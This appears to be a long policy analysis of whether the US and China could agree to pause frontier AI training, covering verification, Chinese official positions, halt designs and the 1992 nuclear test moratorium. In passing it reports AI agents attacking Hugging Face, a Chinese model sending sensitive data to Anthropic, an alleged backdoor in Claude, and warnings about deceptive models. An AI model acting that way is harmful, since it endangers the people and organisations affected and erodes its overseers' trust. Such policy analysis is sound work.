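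Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers military use of AI and does not restrict what developers train. BigGo Finance also reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs among the strains on relations after the summit.

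### Losing the lead

Trump, Bessent and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, all said their main reason for caution was that China might overtake the United States. Johnson called this a national security threat. The argument is stronger if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, because a country whose models are slightly better at AI research could use them to pull further ahead. A lead of a few months, once lost, might then be hard to regain.

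Suppose the best American model, at its normal pace, is nine months away from some dangerous level of ability, and the best Chinese model is six months behind it. A Chinese developer that keeps up its pace reaches that level in month 15. If American companies slow down enough to gain an extra year, they reach it in month 21, six months after the Chinese developer. A lead of three to eight months is therefore too short for American companies to take the extra year or two that Amodei wants and stay ahead.

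Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That is true only if China either agrees to slow down or is unable to keep up. Anthropic relies heavily on the second possibility. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. If a chip shortage halved China's pace in the example, the Chinese developer would need 30 months to reach the dangerous level. The American companies would still reach it nine months earlier, even with their extra year.

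This is the best reply to the objection, but the evidence for it is mixed. Chinese developers produced Kimi K3 and its successor while American chip controls were in force, although some of their progress came from smuggled chips and learning from American models. Bessent himself told Congress on September 15 that Chinese firms distil American closed models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He proposed that America develop more open models of its own. The administration has used chip controls to extend its lead, and has shown no interest in using them to make a slower pace feasible.

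Other critics doubt that a lead in models matters so much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also determine a country's strength. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control any AI powerful enough to outweigh these. Yet he accepts that the country cannot simply stop while China continues. His questions weaken Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter, but they do not show that the lead is worthless.

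### Secret training and foreign inspectors

Inspection would be hard to get right in an agreement with China, because too little could let China go on training in secret and too much might let its inspectors learn how American models work.

Cheating would be easier to hide than under many older arms agreements. A company can use a new model internally for weeks or months before outsiders know it exists, and satellites may be unable to detect better training methods. The two countries also differ in how much outsiders learn about their companies. On the day of the White House accord, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. American officials could hardly count on Chinese newspapers to expose Moonshot in the same way. Singer, who favours investing in verification, concedes that the science is at an early stage and that nobody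 yet knows what is technically possible.

Scher and colleagues designed their proposed agreement with this distrust in mind. The United States and China would lead it, with verification at its centre. Its limits on the size of training runs are well suited to verification, because a very large run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than research. The agreement would also restrict dangerous research, where cheating remains a serious worry because a small team can improve an algorithm without a new data centre. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests borrowing from decades of arms control, in which rivals had to design inspections for periods of little trust. It also calls for a body wider than any one coalition to hold the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

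That last suggestion would alarm anyone who shares Trump's view that a leader should not open up its technology. He was speaking about cooperation in general, but his point applies especially to inspection. An American company stays ahead partly because it knows how to train a model, and an inspector who reads its code and training records could take that knowledge home.

Embedded evaluators offer a partial answer. Anthropic has a lot to lose from a leak, yet by November it had let evaluators start working inside the company. That suggests it thinks outsiders can check its conduct without giving away its methods. But Anthropic chose evaluators it trusted, such as the American nonprofit METR, and Beijing would have no particular reason to believe them. A treaty might need to divide the work, with domestic evaluators looking at code while foreign inspectors count chips and measure electricity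 use. China would learn less that way but also be less certain that the Americans were complying.

### The military's use of the models

The armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly depend on the companies that a halt would affect. Singer describes American AI companies as central collaborators in national security and says Anthropic and others are powering the government's adoption of advanced AI. A military planner could reasonably object that a halt would freeze the tools of American analysts and cyber defenders while an adversary's kept improving. The military would often most want the next model from the company closest to a dangerous threshold.

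However, a training halt would delay only the next generation of models. The Pentagon could keep using the models it already has, adapt its own software to them and buy more chips to run them. The government's treatment of Anthropic also makes it hard to argue that any one supplier is indispensable. The Miami Herald reports that the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, using a power it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and that a court blocked a ban on government use of Anthropic's technology.

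That reply works best for a short halt on one company. Halting all three leading American companies for a year or more would affect the military, especially in cyber defence, where a newer model may find flaws that an older one misses. In October Bessent said that the country was in a "hard scramble to the frontier" and needed to worry more about resilience and defence. His own remarks suggest a compromise in which a halt could exempt work that adapts existing models to protect networks, though inspectors would then have to distinguish that work from training a model to be better at attacking them.

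### Doubt that the danger is real

Trump's "hoax" is the crudest version of a respectable argument, that by slowing down the government would give up a sure advantage to avoid a speculative harm. On this view, earlier warnings came too soon. Amodei says the 2023 proposal to pause AI made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. The incident that alarmed him in 2026 caused minimal economic damage. His prediction about the internet was a personal estimate, and he runs a company that could gain from rules its smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

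The suspicion that the call was meant to protect Anthropic's position is weaker than it looks. Several of Anthropic's biggest competitors supported the call, which they would not do just to help Anthropic, though they might all want protection from newcomers. Some Anthropic employees were also far too pessimistic for their views to be good marketing. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that month over the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These are opinions, but they come from people with access to the models.

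The administration's own conduct shows that at least part of it believes in some of the dangers. Officials took Fable 5 offline in June because they feared what it could do in the wrong hands. Brown reports that Bessent said his talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyber and biological threats from non-state groups. Bessent also worried about Chinese open models that were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones and had no guardrails. The administration disagrees with Amodei about how close the worst dangers are and whether the government should respond by slowing American companies down.

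### Congress

Members of both parties wanted Congress to act, but its leaders had little to vote on. Johnson said on September 13 that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" and that the country must not lose its edge over China. He proposed one big meeting of industry leaders. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted "decisive action now" to slow the pace of development and criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the end of the month. Neither man gave concrete steps, according to ABC7 San Francisco.

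In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for an immediate pause. He argued that if the companies' own leaders admitted to losing control, society should not let them make their products more advanced. As reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, his statement did not make the pause conditional on China.

Garekar found loose proposals circulating by mid-September, including one to address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks and another to ban superintelligent AI, but no attempt at a comprehensive law. Johnson came closest to making American restraint depend on China, in an interview rather than a bill. His condition, that any guardrails must leave America ahead, was looser than a promise to slow down if China did. It would allow testing requirements and perhaps embedded evaluators, but probably not a halt on the leading companies.

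Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. Action has since become even less likely, because any bill the present Congress has not passed will lapse when a new one takes office in January 2027. Amodei's November principles are therefore addressed mostly to the next Congress.

### A condition or a refusal?

American officials often argue as if the United States would slow down if it weren't for China. If that is a real condition, it should be possible to say what China would have to do, how Washington would check it and what Washington would do in return. The officials' public statements in the autumn did not set out these terms.

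Trump's reasons suggest he would refuse. He said on September 26 that he would rather not cooperate because America was leading "by a lot". A Chinese offer to slow down would not change that reason, since America would still be leading. He also called the danger a hoax, and if he believes that, he has no motive to slow down on any terms.

Even so, Trump's stated aim of staying ahead does not rule out every agreement. If both countries stopped and restarted at the same time, and inspectors could catch cheating, America would keep roughly the lead it had. It would give up that lead if the halt bound only America, or bound China later. Trump would probably still refuse a simultaneous halt, because he expects America to win and sees no danger that would justify stopping, but he would need a different argument from the one about China catching up.

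Bessent's position is closer to a condition, because he fears that China will pull away and a verified halt on both sides would address that fear. He has also shown more interest than Trump in what Beijing believes. In October he said that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their open models were, and that an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped to change their minds. He expected them to agree to an emergency notification system. But in May he had said that China came to the table because of America's lead, so he may want to keep extending that lead before offering any shared limits.

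The September accord suggests that the administration can change its position. Sixteen days after Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, he hosted a ceremony at which the companies promised outside audits. But the oversight he accepted let them continue development at the same pace. A mutual slowdown would require him, or a successor, to propose terms that Beijing could accept, and Beijing first responded publicly to Amodei by accusing him of fearmongering.

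## Beijing's answer and its conditions

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown two days after he published it. But Chinese officials and state media made clear in 2026 what they wanted from the United States on AI, and a halt on an American company would give them much of it. Getting them to agree to a halt on a Chinese company would be far harder.

### What the foreign ministry rejected

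At a press briefing on September 14, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development together, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. In the remarks Xinhua published, he did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

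Guo was answering a question about Amodei's essay, which proposed both slowing the AI industry down and holding China back. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger for the United States and the world". He also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

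Chinese commentators focused on the second proposal. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* ("Brakes or no brakes on AI, China gets dragged in"), published by the nationalist news site 观察者网 (2026), said that Amodei wanted any near-term slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, went further in *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (Hu, 2026) ("The US tries its utmost to suffocate China, then chokes itself"), arguing that American elites had turned to extreme ideas because they could not cope with Chinese competition. As evidence of hostility, he cited the CIA deputy director's remark that Chinese AI companies were legitimate targets for espionage.

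Hu's account of Amodei's motives is speculation, but the complaint about the terms is fair. Amodei's plan did include preserving an American lead, so a Chinese official could reasonably read it as an invitation to slow down and stay behind. Singer attributes Beijing's response partly to its fierce opposition to American containment. He doubts that the position is permanent and thinks it could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, as Leicht and Singer report.

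### Xi Jinping and Chen Yixin on control

Two months earlier, Xi Jinping had spoken about AI risk in terms that many Western advocates of a slowdown welcomed. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). That is Beijing's usual objection to American chip controls.

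In the same speech, Xi urged countries to seize a rare historic opportunity, encourage open source and apply AI throughout their economies. He treated control as something a country needs while it develops AI quickly, and did not propose slowing down.

"Control" also has a broader meaning in Chinese policy than in English-language writing on AI safety. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) explains that officials may use the word for political control or for cybersecurity. A model can therefore be out of control because it has escaped its developers or, in another sense, because it tells users what the censors have removed.

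Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put the second sense first in an article he published in September in the journal of China's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen listed six risks, beginning with threats to political, institutional and ideological security. Chen described hostile forces using AI to fabricate rumours cheaply and in bulk. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a partial translation with commentary, summarises the fear that persuasive, human-sounding text produced on an industrial scale could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power.

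Chen was mostly worried about people who would use AI against the party. A halt triggered by a model's ability to attack computers or improve itself would not address propaganda, since much weaker models can already write it. But Chen also named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. His concern about hacking was close to the one that led Washington to restrict Anthropic in June.

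Chen did not want China to develop AI more slowly as a result. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and says innovation must be the primary driving force, with security as the baseline. He called for a system to prevent and control risks, which China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes as a way to keep development healthy and orderly.

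The Center for American Progress suggests that the party's interest in survival could still lead it towards limits. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. The Center thinks Chinese leaders expect such a system to come from an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors, and believe they have their own companies under control. This is a guess about what leaders privately think, though it fits Chen's choice of examples. If it is right, Beijing has a reason besides catching up to want the most advanced American developer stopped, but little reason to stop a Chinese one.

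### The state broadcaster's two principles

Before Amodei's essay appeared, Chinese state media had published terms more detailed than Guo's reply. On August 30 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, posted a long attack on Anthropic that ended with two principles for talks with Washington. Officials often use the account to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post does not bind the government as a ministry statement would.

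Under the first principle, the two sides must separate real security threats from mere technological competition. 凤凰网's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has caught the American disease") complains that Washington treats Chinese models as a threat for being cheaper and more open. It then makes what looks like an offer. According to the Chinese text, capabilities that could really cause serious harm "can be jointly tested and jointly restricted", while normal research, development and commercial use should be free from secret interference. All the participants must draw the line between the two together.

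That comes close to accepting a capability trigger. But the text does not specify whether "restricted" means keeping a dangerous model off the market or stopping the next training run, and it does not define normal development. A company may discover only after training a general-purpose model that the model is very good at hacking, and its government could still call the whole project normal.

Joint testing is also a hard condition to meet. American and British institutes measured Kimi K3's hacking ability in July without China, and the NSA sets the secret threshold in Trump's June order. Neither would count as a limit set by both sides. Chinese testers would need enough access to American models to trust the results, and Washington would worry about what else they learned.

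Under the second principle, the United States must first prove that its rules work on its own companies. The writers ask why Washington should expect China to restrict releases and disclose risks before Washington has investigated Anthropic. They want the purpose, scope and rules of Anthropic's system for identifying users published and the system audited by outsiders. They also call it a retreat that the June order was weakened between its drafting and signing.

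The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met most of this demand. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The June controls on Anthropic were stronger evidence. But Beijing is right that proof is lacking. The federal framework is unpublished and the White House accord of September 29 is voluntary, so a Chinese official cannot check what either requires in practice or count on either to last.

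Beijing agreed to the channel for AI incidents without insisting on full proof. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that it did so three days before American companies signed the accord. But the channel requires very little of Chinese developers, and Beijing might demand more before it limits them.

A developer-specific halt would fit the broadcaster's principles well if both countries had agreed on the trigger. A dangerous ability would trigger the halt, regardless of the model's cost or whether anyone could download it. Because the United States is in the lead, the first company to stop would be American, which would be better proof than an audit.

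### Chinese scholars on pausing

Suspicion of American motives is common among Chinese scholars too, and some of it predates the September essay. On May 14, during Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to slow China's progress in AI. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the timing inexplicable. Three weeks later, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that leading companies in several countries did so together and could verify it.

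In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues noted that Anthropic had filed to go public three days before making that proposal and had released stronger models five days after it. They also cited a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to help the NSA use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese reader could hardly see a company with this record as neutral.

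Yao and colleagues' practical objections would apply even if Anthropic's motives were pure. They too expect cheating to be harder to detect than in nuclear arms control. Developers might produce several generations of models in the time it takes to negotiate a pause, and companies and laboratories outside the agreement would carry on. They conclude that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", but accept Anthropic's point that both the United States and China would have to take part.

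Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the same research centre, supports shared limits. She argues that unless China and the United States adopt common guardrails, each makes itself less secure by seeking safety through technological advantage. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, summarises her views and others' in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Cai wants cooperation to be reciprocal and limited to high-risk matters, including loss of control over autonomous systems. She says China would not let itself be "folded passively" into compliance rules written by the United States alone.

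Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, makes the most detailed proposals. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she recommends starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, then working towards common evaluation methods, shared expectations for pre-release testing, and emergency contacts. She admits that Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left Washington to shape most of it. According to Concordia AI, her colleague Sun Chenghao includes the loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two countries should assess together.

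None of these proposals would stop a training run. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) collects their statements. MIRI is an American research institute that favours an international ban on superintelligence. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause their largest experiments. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, has warned of existential risks from models that learn to deceive people. MIRI also quotes China's UN ambassador saying in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI chose these statements because they were encouraging, so they are a poor guide to Chinese opinion overall. They do show that a scholar in China can argue for a pause without opposing the official line on human control.

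### Why second place matters

Chinese objections to being held back are much stronger against a worldwide halt than against a developer-specific one. In the earlier example, where the Americans lead by six months and both sides advance at the same speed, a worldwide halt would stop the Chinese developer six months behind, while a developer-specific halt would let it catch up before it had to stop.

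The table gives the American lead under three versions of a nine-month halt, counting from the day the American company stops.

| Rule | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt, everyone restarts in month 9 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Developer-specific halt, everyone restarts in month 9 | Level | Level | Level |
| Developer-specific halt, nine months for each developer | Level | Level | 6 months |

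China gains most from the second version. In the third, it catches up for only three months. Beijing would therefore have good reason to press for a common restart date, and Washington for separate ones. Even if they agreed on the trigger, they could still disagree on the restart dates.

If the halt were permanent, a worldwide freeze would keep China six months behind for good, whereas under a developer-specific rule both countries would end up at the same ceiling. American companies would still have more chips to run their models on, but their models would be no better.

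American chip controls would slow Chinese developers, so China would gain less from a halt that binds only American ones. Beijing might then ask for access to chips as part of the deal. If Washington agreed, it would give up its advantage in chips as well as some of its developers' lead.

Beijing's view of a freeze also depends on whether it expects the American lead to grow or shrink. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, the leader may pull away, and a gap frozen at six months could be better for China than no agreement. But the Yuyuan Tantian post says the gap is closing and time is not on Anthropic's side. It cites a Stanford report that puts the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7 percent. If Beijing expects to catch up soon, it has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep China slightly behind.

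### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on October 6, 2026, philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

The first claim fits almost everything Chinese officials said in 2026. Xi and Chen both presented AI as an opportunity China must seize, and Guo objected to a plan designed to keep America ahead. China might still accept some temporary pauses while it was behind, because a short worldwide halt would leave it no further behind. A deal with no end date, or one that Washington could extend by itself, is much more likely to look permanent.

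Trade pressure is meant to outweigh what China would gain by staying out of the deal and catching up. Let *B* be the benefit Beijing expects from training on, *T* the damage that reduced trade would do, and *p* the chance, in Beijing's estimation, that Washington would really carry out the threat. If nothing else matters, China does better by joining when

*pT* > *B*

*T* could be very large, since the United States is one of China's biggest customers. The weak point is *p*, because reduced trade would hurt American companies and consumers too, and China can retaliate. When Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 percent in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two countries settled for a truce. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that rare earths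 were still on the agenda at the September 2026 summit. Beijing might doubt that Trump, who had just called the dangers of AI a hoax, would risk another trade war to slow AI down.

China's handling of American chips gives another reason for doubt. In May 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, or roughly 750,000 in all. Its conditions included a share of the revenue for the US government and testing of the chips in the United States. By late that month Nvidia had delivered none, and Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) blames the American conditions and predicts that China will not accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. Under either explanation,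 Beijing was willing to delay its own companies' access to useful chips rather than depend on Washington's terms.

Xiao recommends nearly the opposite of Goldstein and Salib's approach. She thinks talks would go better if both governments avoided new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a meeting. Each approach probably suits a different stage. A threat made at the start would confirm the suspicion that pacing is a form of containment, and could make it harder for Chinese officials to support a deal at home. Once both countries had accepted a rule, trade penalties for breaking it would look more like enforcement, particularly if they applied to both.

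A developer-specific halt would also require less pressure on China than a freeze. China could catch up to the trigger level without breaking the agreement, so it would gain from cheating only by going beyond that level. Washington would give up its lead in exchange for China's consent, and the threat would only have to make China stop once it reached the trigger.

### If a Chinese company crossed the trigger first

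Beijing would find it fairly easy to accept a halt while American companies were still halted. Accepting one would be harder if DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba reached the trigger first. That could happen even if China did not lead overall, since a Chinese model might be strongest in the one ability that the trigger measures.

Suppose Moonshot crosses the threshold for a halt a month before any American company. Under a shared rule, the Americans would stop a month later, and China would risk only its one-month lead. If the United States had not joined, a nine-month halt would leave China eight months behind, assuming companies in both countries progress at the same speed. Moonshot would then have to catch up with fewer chips than its American competitors. Beijing would expect the same result if the United States had joined but Beijing did not believe American companies would stop.

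Beijing would probably refuse the second arrangement. In an April editorial for the party journal Qiushi, Chen described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials increasingly feared that Mythos could be used against their country and asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. A government with those fears would want an equally strong Chinese model as soon as possible. It could also reverse the broadcaster's second principle by refusing to bind a Chinese company until American ones had stopped.

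The party might restrict a Chinese model for reasons of its own. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, relays a New York Times report that party officials fear advanced AI could help people evade censorship, carry out cyberattacks or develop biological agents. They worry about open models in particular, even though China promotes them abroad. The Center for American Progress notes that some experts took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing might restrict such models if security problems arose.

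A restriction of that kind would most likely stop Moonshot from publishing a model's weights but let the company keep training and the government use the results. Washington did much the same to Anthropic in June. Both governments have an obvious reason to keep a powerful model from others, but they gain nothing comparable by stopping their own companies from making a better one.

Beijing would also need to know that a company had crossed the line. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results with their releases over the past year. The others may test in private, but a foreign government could not rely on that. Official priorities may partly explain why so few publish results. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the party's focus on the risks of harmful information had not wavered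 in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

### Beijing's power over its own companies

The party's leaders could stop a Chinese developer quickly if they decided to. In November 2020 regulators suspended the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. The next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. They also ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi days after it listed in New York, and didn't allow it back for about 18 months. The government then banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

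These cases show that Beijing will impose enormous losses on successful companies, whose owners can do little to resist. Lutnick had to stretch an export law to restrict Anthropic, and a customer challenged him in court within days. A Chinese company would have almost no chance of overturning a similar order backed by the party's leadership.

The actions against Ant and Didi are weaker evidence that Beijing would accept falling behind the United States. Both companies dominated Chinese markets, where a domestic competitor could take over their customers, and no American company stood to gain much from their troubles. The government was trying to strengthen its control over finance, data and private wealth, whereas a developer-specific halt would require it to give up progress in a technology it considers strategic. Its treatment of private technology companies has also softened as the rivalry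 has grown. In February 2025 Xi met their leaders, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's, Liang Wenfeng, and encouraged them to do more.

China already regulates AI more directly than the United States does. It has had rules for generative AI since 2023 and has recently extended them to human-like chatbots and the open-source agent OpenClaw, as Tech Policy Press reports. Companies must submit many public AI services for a security assessment before launch. But the 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they control what Chinese users see but do not restrict training. Beijing would need a new order to impose a training halt, which it could issue quickly.

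Informal pressure can work even faster. According to Xiao, Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in it. Moonshot would be unlikely to ignore a direct instruction from the same government.

Beijing could easily halt a company such as Moonshot with a private instruction, but that would not reassure Washington much. Chinese officials could also privately let the company resume, or move its researchers and chips to a military laboratory. American negotiators would therefore ask for inspections of Chinese data centres, including those of companies that had supposedly stopped training.

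## The American halt on nuclear tests while China kept testing

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1992 and did not resume, even though China kept testing for almost four more years. This is one of the closest precedents for a one-state rule in AI, under which the leader stops while an unbound rival continues. Seven years earlier, however, the United States had refused to join a Soviet halt on testing.

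A government explodes a nuclear device to learn whether a new design works or an old one still does. By the 1980s, treaties had required American and Soviet tests to be held underground and capped their size, but neither country had agreed to stop testing.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985

In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop nuclear testing for five months from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. President Reagan declined to join and instead offered to let Soviet experts watch an American test in Nevada. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*, he said the United States lagged behind Moscow in perfecting sophisticated weapons and would accept a permanent ban only once it could match the Soviet Union.

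In December, Gorbachev improved his offer, writing to Reagan that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if Washington joined the halt, according to Time. Two weeks later, the White House (1985) explained why it was still declining. It said that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium in 1961, with about 40 explosions in a few weeks, and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons safe, reliable and credible. It said a complete ban remained a long-term goal, for a time when verification had improved and the country depended less on nuclear weapons.

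Inspectors might have dealt with the first objection but not the second, because the Reagan administration was modernising its arsenal and would have wanted to test even if it had trusted Gorbachev completely. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium to January 1987, the State Department replied that a halt was not in America's security interests (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). Reagan refused because he thought America was behind, unlike Trump, who thought America was ahead when he refused to slow AI down in 2026 for that reason.

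The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on its own for about 18 months, but resumed when the United States did not follow. Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), a translated Soviet document, contains the plan to resume, made after the United States had kept testing for a year. In February 1987 Moscow offered to return to the moratorium if Washington would stop too. The White House again said that modernisation required tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan A-Tests but Make New Offer*, and Soviet testing restarted that month.

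### The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment

The Soviet Union began another moratorium in October 1990, which Russia continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and France stopped testing in April 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). By then, members of Congress who wanted an American halt had often won votes in the House of Representatives but never a majority in the Senate.

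On August 3, senators voted 68 to 26 for an amendment by the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell, with seventeen Republicans in favour. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* attributes the size of the majority partly to Sam Nunn, the respected chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who backed the amendment despite misgivings about its details. Mitchell argued that an American halt would help Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, resist generals who wanted to revive the country's nuclear programme.

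The amendment became section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992). It divided the future into three periods.

| Period | Tests the law allowed | Tests the United States conducted |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | None | None |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | Up to 15 in total, and no more than five in any reporting period | None |
| After September 30, 1996 | None, unless a foreign state tests after that date | None |

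During the middle period, most tests had to involve warheads with modern safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. The president could add one reliability test in each reporting period by certifying that it was vital to national security, and could let Britain use one of the American slots. Before any of these tests, he had to send Congress a plan and wait 90 days, during which Congress could reject it.

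The last line of the table contains a release clause, meant to reassure senators that the United States would not be bound for ever while others tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the clause. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), he called section 507 "highly objectionable" and complained that it would make American testing depend on another country's actions instead of America's own needs. He wanted a modest number of tests whatever other countries did. His defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had called the legislation "irresponsible".

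Bush signed the bill anyway on October 2, a month before an election. It also funded the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, and a senior Republican told the Los Angeles Times (*Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*) that this made a veto politically impossible. The House had passed the final version by only 224 to 151, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Without the accelerator money, Bush might have successfully vetoed the halt.

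### China's test of October 1993

Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, could have resumed testing in July. Instead, he announced in the White House's *Radio Address by the President* (1993) that he would extend the halt until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests". He granted that more tests could make American weapons somewhat safer and more reliable, but said they would also undermine his efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing. He said that if another country broke the moratorium, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them.

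Within weeks China was preparing to test. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, advised Clinton on September 17 not to threaten an American test in return. In the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993), she wrote that such a threat would probably not change China's plans, partly because the United States would need six to nine months to get ready. She thought an actual test would probably lead Russia, Britain and France to resume testing as well. She proposed a public statement and a personal appeal to China's leaders instead.

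China exploded its device on October 5, although more than 20 countries had asked it not to. That day Clinton ordered the Energy Department to prepare for possible tests in 1994, as he had promised. But the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993) lists four things he would consider before deciding to test: the benefit to American weapons, the response of China and others to his appeal for a moratorium, progress towards a treaty, and the effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

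Congress did not press Clinton to retaliate. Twenty-four senators from both parties signed a letter urging him not to resume testing, according to the South China Morning Post. He extended the halt again and never asked Congress to approve a test.

By the usual count, China conducted seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996. France broke its moratorium with six tests in the South Pacific in 1995 and early 1996. After China's August 1995 test, the White House expressed deep regret and urged Beijing to join the other nuclear powers in a moratorium (*Press Secretary Statement on China Nuclear Test*, 1995).

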